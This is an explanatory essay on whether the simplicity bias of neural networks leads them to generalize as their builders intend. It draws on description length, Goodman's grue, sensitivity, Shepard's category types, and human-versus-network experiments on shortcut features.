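# Whether the simplicity bias of neural networks matches the generalization people intend

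## Why "simple" depends on who is measuring

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, usually gradient descent, runs the network on examples with known answers and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs match those answers. Many rules for turning inputs into outputs fit the same examples but disagree on other inputs, so the examples alone don't determine which rule the network learns. In practice, networks tend to learn rules that are simple by some measure, a tendency called the simplicity bias. Whether this bias helps the people who build a network depends on whether the rules that are simple for the network are also the ones they intended.

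### Two rules that fit the same images

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave an example of the problem that he credited to fellow researcher Ajeya Cotra. Someone trains a network to sort images into two classes, one showing blue objects of one shape and the other showing red objects of another shape, such as blue circles and red squares. The test images have the colors swapped. Sorting by color and sorting by shape both earn a perfect score in training, but they give opposite answers on every test image.

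Hubinger says the network always sorts by color. He describes no experiment to support this, so it is safer to treat the example as a statement of the problem than as evidence about what networks do.

A rule's extension is its behavior on inputs outside the training data. The color rule and the shape rule match on the training images but have different extensions. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one rule over another when both fit the training data. The intended extension is the one that the people who chose the training data had in mind. If they wanted a shape sorter, the color rule is a shortcut, meaning that it fits the training data and is easier for the network than the intended rule, but departs from the intended rule on other inputs. If they wanted a color sorter, the same network with the same weights would count as a success. The images don't indicate which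 sorter they wanted. The color-swapped images are out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from a different source or situation than the training data.

Sorting by color and sorting by shape are two of the four rules that fit the training images. The images contain only two of the four possible pairings of color and shape, and a rule can put each of the two missing pairings in either class.

| Rule | Blue square | Red circle |
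|---|---|---|
| Sort by color | first class | second class |
| Sort by shape | second class | first class |
| Second class only if red and square | first class | first class |
| Second class if red or square | second class | second class |

One more labeled example still leaves more than one rule that fits. If the makers add a red circle to the first class, the color rule no longer fits, but the shape rule and the "red and square" rule both do. With more features, the number of rules that fit grows rapidly. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different inputs, and after training on 500 of them, 2^524 rules still fit perfectly. Something other than the data must determine which rule the network learns. If this is a preference for simple rules, we need to ask what makes a rule simple.

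### Description length and the constant that does not go away

The most general measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to write a rule down in a given language or code. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald illustrates it with sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly contains the whole sequence. A rule can also be written as a sequence, by listing its outputs for all possible inputs in a fixed order. For example, if the inputs are blue circle, blue square, red circle and red square, and the two classes are labeled 0 and 1, the color rule is 0011 and the shape rule is 0101.

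If the language is a general-purpose programming language, the length of the shortest program has a name, Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. For a language $L$ and a string $x$,

$$K_L(x) = \min\{\,\text{length of } p : p \text{ is a program in } L \text{ that prints } x \text{ and halts}\,\}.$$

Few strings can be compressed much. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that fewer than one string in $2^k$ has a program more than $k$ bits shorter than itself, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can return the complexity of every string. Anyone who wants a number therefore has to use a stand-in, such as the size of the file after ordinary compression.

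The definition mentions a language, which looks like a serious weakness. The standard defense is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant $C$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C.$$

For the proof, let the two languages be LISP and Java. Someone can write a compiler in LISP that translates Java programs. Putting that compiler in front of the shortest Java program that prints $x$ gives a LISP program that prints $x$. So the shortest LISP program for $x$ is longer than the shortest Java one by at most the length of the compiler. The same argument works in the other direction, and neither compiler depends on $x$.

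A fixed constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can determine which of two short rules counts as simpler. Suppose rule A is shorter than rule B in the first language. The second language can add up to $C$ bits to A and take up to $C$ bits off B, so the theorem guarantees the same order only if the original gap is larger than $2C$. Even with a tiny compiler of 10,000 bits (a little over a kilobyte), the theorem guarantees the order only if the rules' lengths differ by more than 20,000 bits.

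A language that reverses the order of A and B is easy to build. Suppose the shortest program for A is 20 bits long in some language, and the shortest for B is 60. In a new language, any program that starts with 1 prints B, and any program that starts with 0 runs the rest of its text as a program in the old language. The new language can still do everything the old one could, but the shortest program for B is now 1 bit long and the shortest for A is 21. B is now simpler than A, even though the constant between the two languages is only 59 bits.

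*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) proves in general that, for any finite body of data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, one can choose a language that gives the hypotheses whatever relative lengths one likes. Choosing the simplest language doesn't help, because every language comes out simplest when it is used to do the measuring. Grünwald and Vitányi themselves accept this limitation. They say that the theory is about what happens as strings grow, and that it does not mean much to say one particular string has a complexity of exactly so many bits.

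### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point with ordinary words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Given some future date, an object is "grue" if it is observed before that date and is green, or is not observed before that date and is blue. "Bleen" is defined the same way with the colors swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for any emerald first observed after the date.

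Goodman argued that the green hypothesis is simpler only for speakers who start with green and blue. Most people find grue contrived because its definition includes a date. But a speaker who starts with grue and bleen would find green contrived, because they have to define it as "grue if first observed before the date, and bleen otherwise".

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies the puzzle to programs. Suppose a learner has seen ten zeros in a row and must predict the next digit. A Python program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever needs a counter and takes about six. But on a "gruesome" machine, which has different basic operations, the second sequence has the shorter program, so a learner that favored short programs on that machine would predict a one.

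The colored shapes have the same structure. A pairing is "odd" if it is a blue square or a red circle. No training image is odd, just as no emerald in the evidence comes from after the date. In a language with words for color and oddness but not shape, the shape rule is "go by color, but reverse the answer if the pairing is odd". If the language has words for shape instead of color, the color rule needs the extra clause.

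Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) grants that vocabulary can matter for emeralds but treats grue as a "small-n effect" that fades as learning problems get more complicated. A speaker of the grue language can define green once and reuse it, so the definition adds only a fixed length to any rule. This argument holds for the total length of a large rule, but it is weaker for a choice between two large rules that share nearly all their parts. A color sorter and a shape sorter may both contain a lot of image-processing machinery, but the shared machinery cancels in the comparison, and the remaining difference can be short enough for vocabulary to matter.

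A second reply concerns Solomonoff prediction, an idealized method that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Neth explains that versions of the method built on different languages come to agree as data accumulate. But the ideal method is uncomputable, and he shows that its computable approximations, which are all that a person or a machine could ever run, do not always come to agree. In the colored shapes example, even a million more blue circles and red squares would not separate color from shape, because the color rule and the shape rule agree on every one of them.

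Goodman argued that people prefer "green" to "grue" because "green" has a long record of successful use in predictions and "grue" has none. W. V. Quine, another American philosopher, pointed to an inborn sense of which things are similar, and suggested that natural selection favored creatures whose sense of similarity led to good predictions. Either answer explains why people agree with each other, but neither carries over to a network, which has no such history. A network's basic vocabulary is instead whatever its architecture, input format and training procedure make easy to learn. A digital image stores color directly, as red, green and blue values for each pixel, whereas shape exists only in the relations among many pixels. Color may therefore be closer to a basic word for a network that reads pixels, but that is a guess that only experiments can check.

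### Sensitivity, a measure that researchers can compute

Because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, work on real networks often uses sensitivity, which is how often a rule's output changes when one part of the input changes. Write an input $x$ as $n$ bits, and let $x^{(i)}$ be the same input with bit $i$ flipped. For a rule $f$ that outputs 0 or 1, the average sensitivity is

$$S(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) \neq f(x^{(i)})\big],$$

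where the term inside the sums is 1 if the flip changes the output and 0 if it does not. The result is the average number of bits whose flip would change the answer. Dividing by $n$ turns it into a share of all possible flips.

With three bits there are eight inputs. The rule "copy the first bit" has a sensitivity of 1, because exactly one flip changes the output on every input. Under "go with the majority", no single flip changes the output for 000 or 111, but two of the three possible flips do for each of the other six inputs, so the sensitivity is 12/8, or 1.5. The parity rule, which outputs 1 when the number of ones is odd, has a sensitivity of 3, the maximum, because every flip changes the output.

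For continuous inputs, the counterpart of sensitivity is frequency, meaning how rapidly the output oscillates as the input changes. Networks tend to learn the low-frequency part of a pattern before the high-frequency part, so they usually interpolate smoothly between training points.

Sensitivity and description length can rank the same rules very differently, even before we consider what people find simple. Parity over a thousand bits has a very short program but the highest possible sensitivity. Conversely, a rule on ten bits that outputs 1 for twenty randomly chosen inputs and 0 for the other 1,004 has a sensitivity of at most 0.4, well below that of copying one bit. Yet a typical rule of this kind takes well over 100 bits to write down, because the description has to list the twenty inputs. Different rules can also tie on a measure. If color and shape are one bit each, all four rules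 in the table above have a sensitivity of exactly 1.

### When a simplicity bias gives the intended rule

A simplicity bias leads a network to generalize as people intend only if the intended rule is the simplest, by the network's own measure, of all the rules that fit the training data. If even one other rule that fits is simpler, the bias favors that rule, even when the intended rule is simpler than most of the alternatives. Some participants in the debate over AI risk take the simplicity bias as grounds to expect that networks will generalize the way people want, and their inference depends on this condition.

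Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, work with an idealized learner of this kind, which returns the shortest rule that matches the true rule $f^*$ on every observed input. If the true rule takes $|f^*|$ bits and the learner sees $n$ examples drawn independently from one source, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error rate on new inputs from that source is at most

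$$\frac{|f^*|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a rule of 100 bits, 10,000 examples and 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 0.7 percent. In this sense, theory justifies a preference for simplicity. But the bound covers only inputs from the same source as the examples. A learner that returned the color rule would satisfy it on ordinary images and still get every color-swapped image wrong.

Their own case involves language models that solve a problem by writing out every step in one long text. If a partial result stays visible in that text and happens to equal the final answer on every training problem, copying it is a shorter rule than doing the remaining work. Yang and colleagues report that such models failed on solutions only modestly longer than those in training, while models that saw just the current subproblem stayed accurate on much longer ones. Restricting what the learner can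 read removes the shortcut from the ranking. Converting the images of colored shapes to gray, with the two colors at equal brightness, would likewise remove every rule about color, but someone would have to know in advance that color should be hidden.

A real network favors simplicity less strictly than this idealized learner. Its bias may only make each simple rule more likely than each complicated one, which does not ensure a simple outcome. If every added bit halves a rule's probability but doubles the number of rules, then the rules of each length have the same total probability. There may also be no single ranking of rules by simplicity. Hubinger distinguished a picture in which similar training runs all reach the same simple rule from one in which the result depends on what the network happened to learn early on. He leaned slightly toward the first but thought both were plausible.

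Even a network with a strong simplicity bias and a stable ranking of rules can fail to generalize as people intend. One possible reason is that people rank the rules differently. For example, a person might see shape as the obvious difference between blue circles and red squares, while the network ranks color first. In that case, anything that brings the network's measure of simplicity closer to the human one should help, whether it changes the architecture or how the images reach the network.

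Even if people and the network rank the rules the same way, the simplest rule may not be the one anybody wanted. Hubinger mentions an agent that researchers trained to collect a gold coin in CoinRun, a simple video game. In training the coin always lay at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to run to the right. "Go right" is arguably the simpler rule for a person as well. The researchers preferred "get the coin" because they knew what the game was for, but the training levels did not contain that information. A network that judged simplicity exactly as people do could therefore make the same mistake. More information about the intention helps, and in this case moving the coin during training was an easy way to provide it.

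It is impossible to tell from a network's errors alone which kind of failure caused them. To find out, researchers have to give people the same examples, without telling them what the examples are for, and see how they generalize.

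## Small logical categories, where people and networks can be compared directly

Categories built from a few yes-or-no features suit this comparison because they have few enough possible inputs to list. A rule over such features is called a Boolean function. Seven features allow 128 inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones, one for each input, describes the whole function. Three features allow only eight inputs. A person can work through a few hundred examples in about twenty minutes, and a network can go through exactly the same ones.

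### Simple rules from random weights

Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), measured the simplicity bias before any training. They set the weights of a network with seven binary inputs at random, recorded which Boolean function it computed across all 128 input combinations, and repeated this 100 million times. A small number of simple functions turned up again and again. There are about 3 × 10^38 Boolean functions of seven inputs, so if random weights produced them all equally often, the same function would practically never turn up twice.

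To score simplicity, they compressed each function's 128-bit string and used the result as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. The probability $P(f)$ of a function $f$ and its estimated complexity $\tilde{K}(f)$ approximately obey the bound

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that don't depend on $f$. The bound is a ceiling. A simple function can still be rare, but a complicated one can't be common, and each additional $1/a$ bits of complexity cuts the ceiling in half.

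The maximum probability of any single function falls as its complexity rises, but this doesn't guarantee a simple outcome, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each added bit of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found that these two effects nearly cancel in a network with ordinary initial weights, so all levels of complexity are about equally likely overall.

They then deliberately weakened the bias. In networks whose units use a curve called tanh, drawing the initial weights from a wider bell curve makes complicated functions more likely, so they compared standard deviations of 1 and 8. By their estimate, the wider setting still produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as the average function. But most of the functions it produced were complicated. A small change in the exponent is enough to cause this. If each added bit multiplies a function's probability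 by 2^-0.9 instead of 2^-1, functions with 120 bits of complexity are, as a group, about a thousand times as likely as functions with 20.

To test whether the bias matters after training, researchers trained networks on 64 of a target function's 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test. The strongly biased network did far better than the weakly biased one on simple targets, but both did badly on very complicated ones.

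The two networks also erred in opposite directions. Over 1,000 training runs on each of three targets that the experimenters chose, the weakly biased network typically learned functions more complicated than the target. The strongly biased network did better, but the function it learned most often was typically simpler than the target and fit the same examples.

Training itself seems to contribute little to this bias. Mingard and colleagues predicted where training would end by taking the probability of each function under random sampling and ruling out functions that disagreed with the training examples. They grouped the functions by complexity to make the calculation feasible, and the prediction captured the main trends in the trained networks. They allow that gradient descent may add useful biases of its own, especially in networks that learn their own features from large datasets. They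 could not calculate the full prediction for handwritten digits and small photographs, but drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution again made networks generalize worse.

All these results depend on the choice of targets. The strongly biased network, the weakly biased network and random guessing do equally badly on average across all possible targets.

### Tasks that call for a different bias

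The strength of the bias depends partly on the activation function, a curve that each unit applies to its summed input. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Teney, Jiang and colleagues, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), searched for curves that improve accuracy on held-out data. An inner loop trained a network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve. They measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples, which is similar to sensitivity.

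For standard image classification, the search started from ReLU and ended on a smoothed version that practitioners already use, with almost no improvement. The researchers then kept the images but had the network output a handwritten digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. On this task, the learned activation functions clearly beat ReLU, and networks with more complex outputs were more accurate. Across 16 datasets of table-like records, learned activation functions closed the gap between networks and decision trees, although low complexity still worked better on some of those datasets. On images built to contain a shortcut, changing the activation function alone changed which part of the image the network relied on.

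The most striking case was an arithmetic task: adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 27. ReLU networks first memorized the training sums and only much later got new sums right. Networks with a learned activation curve in place of ReLU reached the right answers about ten times faster. A person can state this rule in one line, but it is complex for a network because changing either number changes the answer, which makes the rule's sensitivity high.

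Teney and colleagues used small networks, and their search selected for accuracy, not complexity. Complexity rose as accuracy improved, but it may not explain all of the improvement. On one dataset of house numbers, networks with equally complex outputs differed in accuracy, so the curves must also have changed something that the complexity measure doesn't capture.

### Six ways to divide eight objects

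In 1961, the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a now-standard experiment on which logical rules people find easy. They asked volunteers to sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differed in three yes-or-no features, such as size, shape and shading. There are only six ways to divide them if we ignore which feature plays which part.

| Type | Rule | Average sensitivity | Length of shortest formula |
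|---|---|---|---|
| I | One feature decides | 1 | 1 |
| II | Exclusive-or: whether two features match | 2 | 4 |
| III | One feature decides which of the other two to go by | 1.5 | 4 |
| IV | Majority of the three features | 1.5 | 5 |
| V | One feature decides, with two exceptions | 2 | 6 |
| VI | Parity: whether the number of "yes" features is odd | 3 | 10 |

The last column gives the length of the shortest formula for each category that uses only AND, OR and NOT, where length is the total number of times features appear. For example, the Type II category "(black and triangle) or (white and square)" has a length of four.

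*Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) reviews the results of these experiments. In the classic result, adults learn Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which tie, and finally Type VI. In 2000 the psychologist Jacob Feldman proposed that a category is harder to learn the longer its shortest formula is. His proposal predicts the broad order correctly, and it made description length a serious candidate for the measure of simplicity people use.

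Formula length doesn't perfectly match how quickly people learn, though. In the table, Types II and III have formulas of the same length, but people in the classic experiments learned Type II faster. Type V has a longer formula than Type III, but people learned both at the same speed. Feldman used rules of thumb to shorten his formulas, so his counts could differ from those in the table.

Like all description lengths, these counts also depend on the vocabulary, in this case on which connectives are basic. If exclusive-or were a basic connective like AND, then parity, the category people find hardest, would need only three mentions of a feature, while majority, a category of medium difficulty, would still need five. Feldman's proposal is therefore partly a claim about which connectives people use when they think.

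### People and networks on the same trials

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared people and networks on a Type V category. They recruited 207 people online to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs varied in wings, antennae and body pattern. Sorting by one of these features, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. Each person completed 240 trials in five blocks, with feedback after every answer, and then sorted each of the eight bugs twice without feedback.

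Everyone saw the two exceptions equally often, but at different times. One group, with no curriculum, saw the same number of exceptions in every block. A second group, on a simple-to-complex curriculum, saw none in the first block and then a steadily rising share, reaching half of the last block. A third group saw the same blocks in reverse order. For each person, the researchers trained one small network, with 32 hidden units, on that person's exact sequence of bugs. They worked out which strategy best matched each person's and each network's answers. The shares matched to each strategy at the final test were as follows.

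| Curriculum | Learner | Rule plus exceptions | Rule only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | People | 65.3% | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| Simple to complex | Networks | 51.4% | 19.4% | 29.2% |
| None | People | 44.4% | 30.2% | 25.4% |
| None | Networks | 41.3% | 39.7% | 19.0% |
| Complex to simple | People | 19.4% | 56.9% | 23.6% |
| Complex to simple | Networks | 29.2% | 58.3% | 12.5% |

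People and networks both started with the simple rule. Without a curriculum, 47.6 percent of people were using only the single-feature rule by the third block, while 25.4 percent had also learned the exceptions. In the first block, people got only 44 percent of the exceptions right. This is below chance, as happens when someone applies the simple rule to the bugs that break it. Accuracy on the exceptions also fell below chance in all 63 networks trained without a curriculum.

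Starting with the simple cases helped both people and networks get past the simple rule, while the reverse order left more than half of each group still using the simple rule. But in the networks, the harm from the reverse order depended on which bugs they had seen last. When the researchers added one more block with an ordinary mix of bugs, the harm disappeared and the benefit of starting simple remained. They ran this check only on the networks, so the harm to people could have another cause.

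People and networks do match, but less closely than the table might suggest. Averaged over strategies, blocks and curricula, their shares differed by about 9 percentage points. When the researchers shuffled the networks among the three curricula, the difference grew only to 12 points, so much of the resemblance doesn't depend on the curriculum. Some of it also comes from tuning. The researchers tried 35 combinations of learning rate and internal noise, and kept the one whose learning curves came closest to the human ones. The benefit of starting simple appeared in 34 of the 35, so it doesn't depend on that choice. Starting simple also made people more accurate on the ordinary bugs, but it made the networks slightly less accurate on them.

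Rubruck and colleagues attribute the persistence of the simple rule to how the network learns early in training. A network that starts from small weights first learns the most predictive feature, and its hidden units barely respond to the other two. Gradient descent adjusts a connection only in proportion to the signal passing through it, so the network is slow to learn the other features later. Introducing exceptions gradually gives it more chances to learn them.

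If that account is right, learners who have practiced a single-feature rule should have more to undo and gain more from the curriculum. A second experiment tested this with 1,027 people and a matching network for each. Half the people first practiced a single-feature rule on a different set of bugs, and the other half practiced an exclusive-or. After single-feature practice, the curriculum raised the share of people who mastered the exceptions by the last block from 41.7 to 78.8 percent. After exclusive-or practice, the curriculum raised it from 51.4 to 73.4 percent. The networks also gained more from the curriculum after single-feature practice, but this difference disappeared when the researchers froze the hidden layer so that early practice could not reshape it.

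Goodman's answer to the grue puzzle did not apply to a new network, because such a network has no record of past predictions to make one kind of rule more natural than another. A few hundred trials were enough to supply a record, and it shifted people and networks in the same direction. What counts as simple therefore depends partly on the learner's past experience, and people have a lifetime of practice that the networks lack.

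The experiment doesn't show how people or networks would choose among several rules that all fit. In every block except the first for the simple-to-complex group and the last for the complex-to-simple group, training included all eight bugs, so only one rule fit everything. The simple rule was a step toward learning that rule, and nobody had to apply a rule to an unfamiliar bug.

A smaller pilot came closer to testing extensions. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, had 87 people learn to sort cartoon bees and then showed them bees with one feature hidden, without feedback. The key analysis used a category where any of the three features could serve as a first simple rule, so people could start with different rules. The more someone had relied on a feature during learning, the more they relied on it for the partly hidden bees. The early rule apparently still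 influenced them, even though everyone in this analysis had learned to do better than the simple rule by then.

The analysis covers only 20 people, and the researchers report no matching test for networks. They did find that the sensitivity of the rules used by both people and networks rose during learning.

### Exclusive-or against majority

A single-feature rule is the simplest in the table by both sensitivity and formula length, so an experiment comparing it with a rule with exceptions can't show whether people and networks share a measure of simplicity or merely agree on this case. Exclusive-or and majority make a better test because the two measures rank them differently. Changing one of the three features at random flips the answer two-thirds of the time under exclusive-or and half the time under majority, so majority is simpler by sensitivity. Exclusive-or is simpler by formula length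 because its formula has four mentions of features, while majority's has five.

People follow both orders of difficulty, depending on the circumstances. Pape and colleagues point out that the classic result, in which exclusive-or is the second easiest type, comes from adults sorting objects whose features are easy to tell apart. When the features blend together, as the brightness, hue and saturation of a color do, adults find exclusive-or harder than Types III, IV and V. Four rhesus monkeys also found it harder than those three types. Children aged three, five and eight found exclusive-or the hardest of Types I to IV.

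The full order for blended features is I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Average sensitivity gives the same order but ties IV with III and V with II. The classic result is also less secure than it looks, because in experiments that Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues published in 2012, adults learned exclusive-or no faster than Types III to V unless the instructions encouraged them to look for rules or attend to particular features.

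Pape and colleagues offer an explanation based on how uncertain a learner remains about the group after seeing some of the features. Uncertainty is 1 bit when both groups are equally likely and 0 when the answer is settled. Under exclusive-or, knowing any single feature leaves 1 bit. Knowing both relevant features leaves 0 bits, but each of the other two pairs leaves 1 bit, so the average over pairs is 2/3 of a bit. Under majority, any single feature leaves 0.81 bits and any pair leaves 0.5 bits on average.

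Now add up the uncertainty with no features, one feature and two features known. If the learner always picks the most informative features, the totals are

$$\text{exclusive-or: } 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, \qquad \text{majority: } 1 + 0.81 + 0.5 = 2.31,$$

and exclusive-or comes out easier. If the learner can't pick, and the sum uses the average over features, then exclusive-or rises to 2.67, majority stays at 2.31, and the order reverses. On this account, exclusive-or is easy for someone who can single out two features and ignore the third. People can do that with shape and shading but not with hue and brightness.

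A plain network, meaning one without a separate mechanism for attending to particular features, should learn majority before exclusive-or, as sensitivity implies. Each feature alone predicts the group correctly for six of the eight objects under majority but only four under exclusive-or, so a network that starts from small weights has almost no signal from which to learn exclusive-or at first. This predicted order is an inference from how such networks learn, and the experiments with bugs and bees do not test it directly.

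Pape and colleagues list a network with built-in attention among the models that can reproduce both human orders. This network, created by the psychologist John Kruschke in 1992, learns how much weight to give each feature. Plain networks lack this attention mechanism, so we can infer little about them from its success.

Another possible remedy is to change a network's starting weights instead of adding attention. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) did this with an ordinary kind of network in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*. They generated 10,000 practice categories with a procedure that favors short formulas, and adjusted the starting weights until the network could learn a new category of this kind from a few examples. On the six Shepard types, the network's errors then followed the classic human order, with exclusive-or second easiest. But when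 many of the practice examples had wrong labels, exclusive-or was harder than Type III.

Marinescu and colleagues also tested how their network extends a category to new objects. In an older experiment using objects with four features, people learned labels for nine of the 16 possible objects and then classified all 16. Several rules fit the nine fairly well, so people's answers on the other seven show which rules they favor. People put one of the new objects in the first group 82 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time. The network with practice put them there 84 and 19 percent of the time, and across all 16 objects its answers accounted for 95 percent of the variation in people's answers.

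A network without the practice gave every object the same 52 percent, including the nine it had trained on. It is a poor comparison because it learned nothing from its brief training, so its answers can't show how it would extend a category it had learned. The result for the practiced network is more useful because it shows that practice can bring a network's ranking of rules close to the human one without any change to the basic design. But the researchers already had a good model of the human ranking from which to generate the practice. No such model exists for most of what people want networks to learn.

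### Concepts learned from a prompt

Large language models can learn a category from examples in their prompt, without any change to their weights. Their training on vast amounts of human writing might also have given them a more human sense of what is simple. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) tested four models from the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. In each prompt, the models saw 20 labeled examples of an invented word, "bnik", such as whether Alice has bnik of the apples if she has 3 out of 10, and then had to label a new case. The researchers scored each concept by the number of operations in its shortest formula. "Less than 5" needs one operation, and "between 5 and 10" needs three.

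As the formulas grew from one operation to five, accuracy fell from 90 to 74 percent for the largest model, Qwen2-72B, and from 83 to 66 percent for the smallest of the Gemma models. All four models showed a strong negative correlation between length and average accuracy (−0.85 or lower), but each correlation is based on five averages, and the one for Qwen2-72B was not quite statistically significant. The researchers did not test people on the task. They compare the models with the general finding, from Feldman onward, that longer formulas are harder for people to learn.

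When two concepts covered almost the same numbers, Wang and colleagues discarded the longer one. For example, "more than 5, except 7" differs from "more than 5" only at 7, so a model that had learned the simpler concept would look as if it had learned the longer one. Discarding the longer concepts made the accuracy scores easier to interpret, but it removed many of the cases that matter most for intended extensions, where a model would be most likely to learn a shortcut.

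The results don't show which measure of simplicity the models follow, either. Longer formulas in this set tend to produce more changes of answer. As the number of apples rises, for example, the answer for "less than 5" changes once, while the answer for "between 5 and 10" changes twice. A bias toward short descriptions and a bias toward low sensitivity would therefore both lower accuracy on longer formulas. The same ambiguity affects a 2022 study by Fausto Carcassi and Jakub Szymanik, which Wang and colleagues cite as evidence that networks trained from scratch share the human bias toward short formulas. To separate the two measures, someone would have to test a language model on pairs like exclusive-or and majority, where the more sensitive rule has the shorter formula.

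## Datasets built with one easy rule and one hard rule

Most of the experiments on small categories had only one rule that fit all the training data, so they could show which rules are hard for a network to learn, but not which rule it learns when more than one fits. To test that, researchers build datasets in which an easy feature and a hard feature both predict the label. After training, they break the link between one of the features and the label and check whether the network's accuracy falls. Because they made the data, they know what the competing rules were.

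### One cut or several

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) introduced the design that much of the later work builds on in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each input combines 50 features, and any one of them is enough to tell the two classes apart. One is a "linear" feature, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut at zero sorts every example. The other 49 are "slab" features, whose values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so a rule based on one of them needs four cuts. Shah and colleagues measure complexity by the number of cuts. This is close to sensitivity, because each cut is a point where the answer changes as the feature's value rises.

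To find out whether a trained network uses a feature, researchers replace the feature's value in each test example with the value from another example drawn at random. The scrambled values still look normal but carry no information about the class. If accuracy drops to 50 percent, the network depended entirely on that feature. If accuracy doesn't change, the network didn't use it.

In three kinds of network, scrambling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 49 slab features at once had no effect, even on the networks' confidence. One of the networks also relied on a single linear feature and used none of 249 slab features. The networks could learn the slab features, since their accuracy reached 100 percent when the researchers removed the linear feature and trained them on the same number of examples.

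The preference also persisted under changes to the activation function, the optimizer and the usual methods for preventing overfitting. Mingard and colleagues had weakened the simplicity bias of tanh networks by starting from larger weights, but here making the starting weights ten times larger or smaller made no difference. Prior training did matter: a network that already relied on slabs with seven bands before it was trained on data with the linear feature went on to use both. When Shah and colleagues instead started from a mix of that network's weights and a random network's, with the random weights making up at least half, the network used only the linear feature after training on the new data.

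They also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, on data with one linear feature, one slab feature with three bands, and many features of pure noise. After a short period of training, the network classifies almost everything correctly, but its slab weights have barely moved from their starting values. One class always has a slab value of 0, and the other has +1 or −1 equally often, so the slab feature averages zero in both classes and small slab weights get almost no gradient. Exclusive-or is hard for a plain network for a similar reason. The linear feature has a different average in each class, so its weights grow at every step.

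### Digits joined to vehicles

To make a version with real images, Shah and colleagues stacked handwritten digits from MNIST on top of small photographs from CIFAR-10, both standard image datasets. Every image in one class showed a zero above an automobile, and every image in the other showed a one above a truck. They trained four well-known image networks on 50,000 of these stacked images.

All four networks relied on the digit. The researchers scored them on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the classes and 0.5 is chance. On this dataset and two others with different digits and vehicles, scrambling the digits lowered the scores to between 0.50 and 0.54, while scrambling the vehicles left every score at 1.00. Yet one of the networks reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

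As with the colored shapes, nothing makes one rule the intended one, so the network's use of the digit is not necessarily a failure. A person who saw these images without an explanation might well go by the digit too, but Shah and colleagues did not ask anyone.

A second experiment weakens that explanation. It paired a noisy linear feature with 49 slab features of seven bands each, every one of which still predicted the class perfectly. In one example in ten, the linear value was unrelated to the class, so a network that used only this feature could get at most 95 percent right. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network and kept the best. Trained on 40,000 examples, the networks got 94 to 95 percent of the test examples right and memorized most of the noisy training examples. As before, scrambling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance.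 When the linear feature was removed, the same number of training examples was enough to reach about 100 percent.

In this case the bias lowers accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. Whoever chose the labels would presumably have preferred the rule that is always right.

Two common remedies did little. One was to use an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks. Ensembles help when their networks differ, but the simplicity bias prevents this. On data where half the linear values were noise, single networks got 75 percent right, and so did ensembles of three, five and ten, because every network relied on the same noisy feature and made the same mistakes. When all the features were equally complex slabs, and training data was scarce enough that single networks again got about 75 percent, an ensemble of ten improved accuracy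 by about 20 percent because its networks happened to rely on different slabs.

Adversarial training teaches a network on inputs altered slightly to make it err. On the joined images, it raised accuracy on such inputs from almost zero to at least 98 percent, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the vehicles. The accuracies they list under the heading for scrambled vehicles are close to 50 percent, which would mean that the networks did use the vehicles, but the rest of the paper suggests that the heading is a mistake. On synthetic data with ten five-band slabs and ten seven-band slabs, adversarially trained networks used several of the simpler five-band slabs at once and none of the seven-band slabs. Training failed when it aimed to protect against larger changes, which would have required using both kinds.

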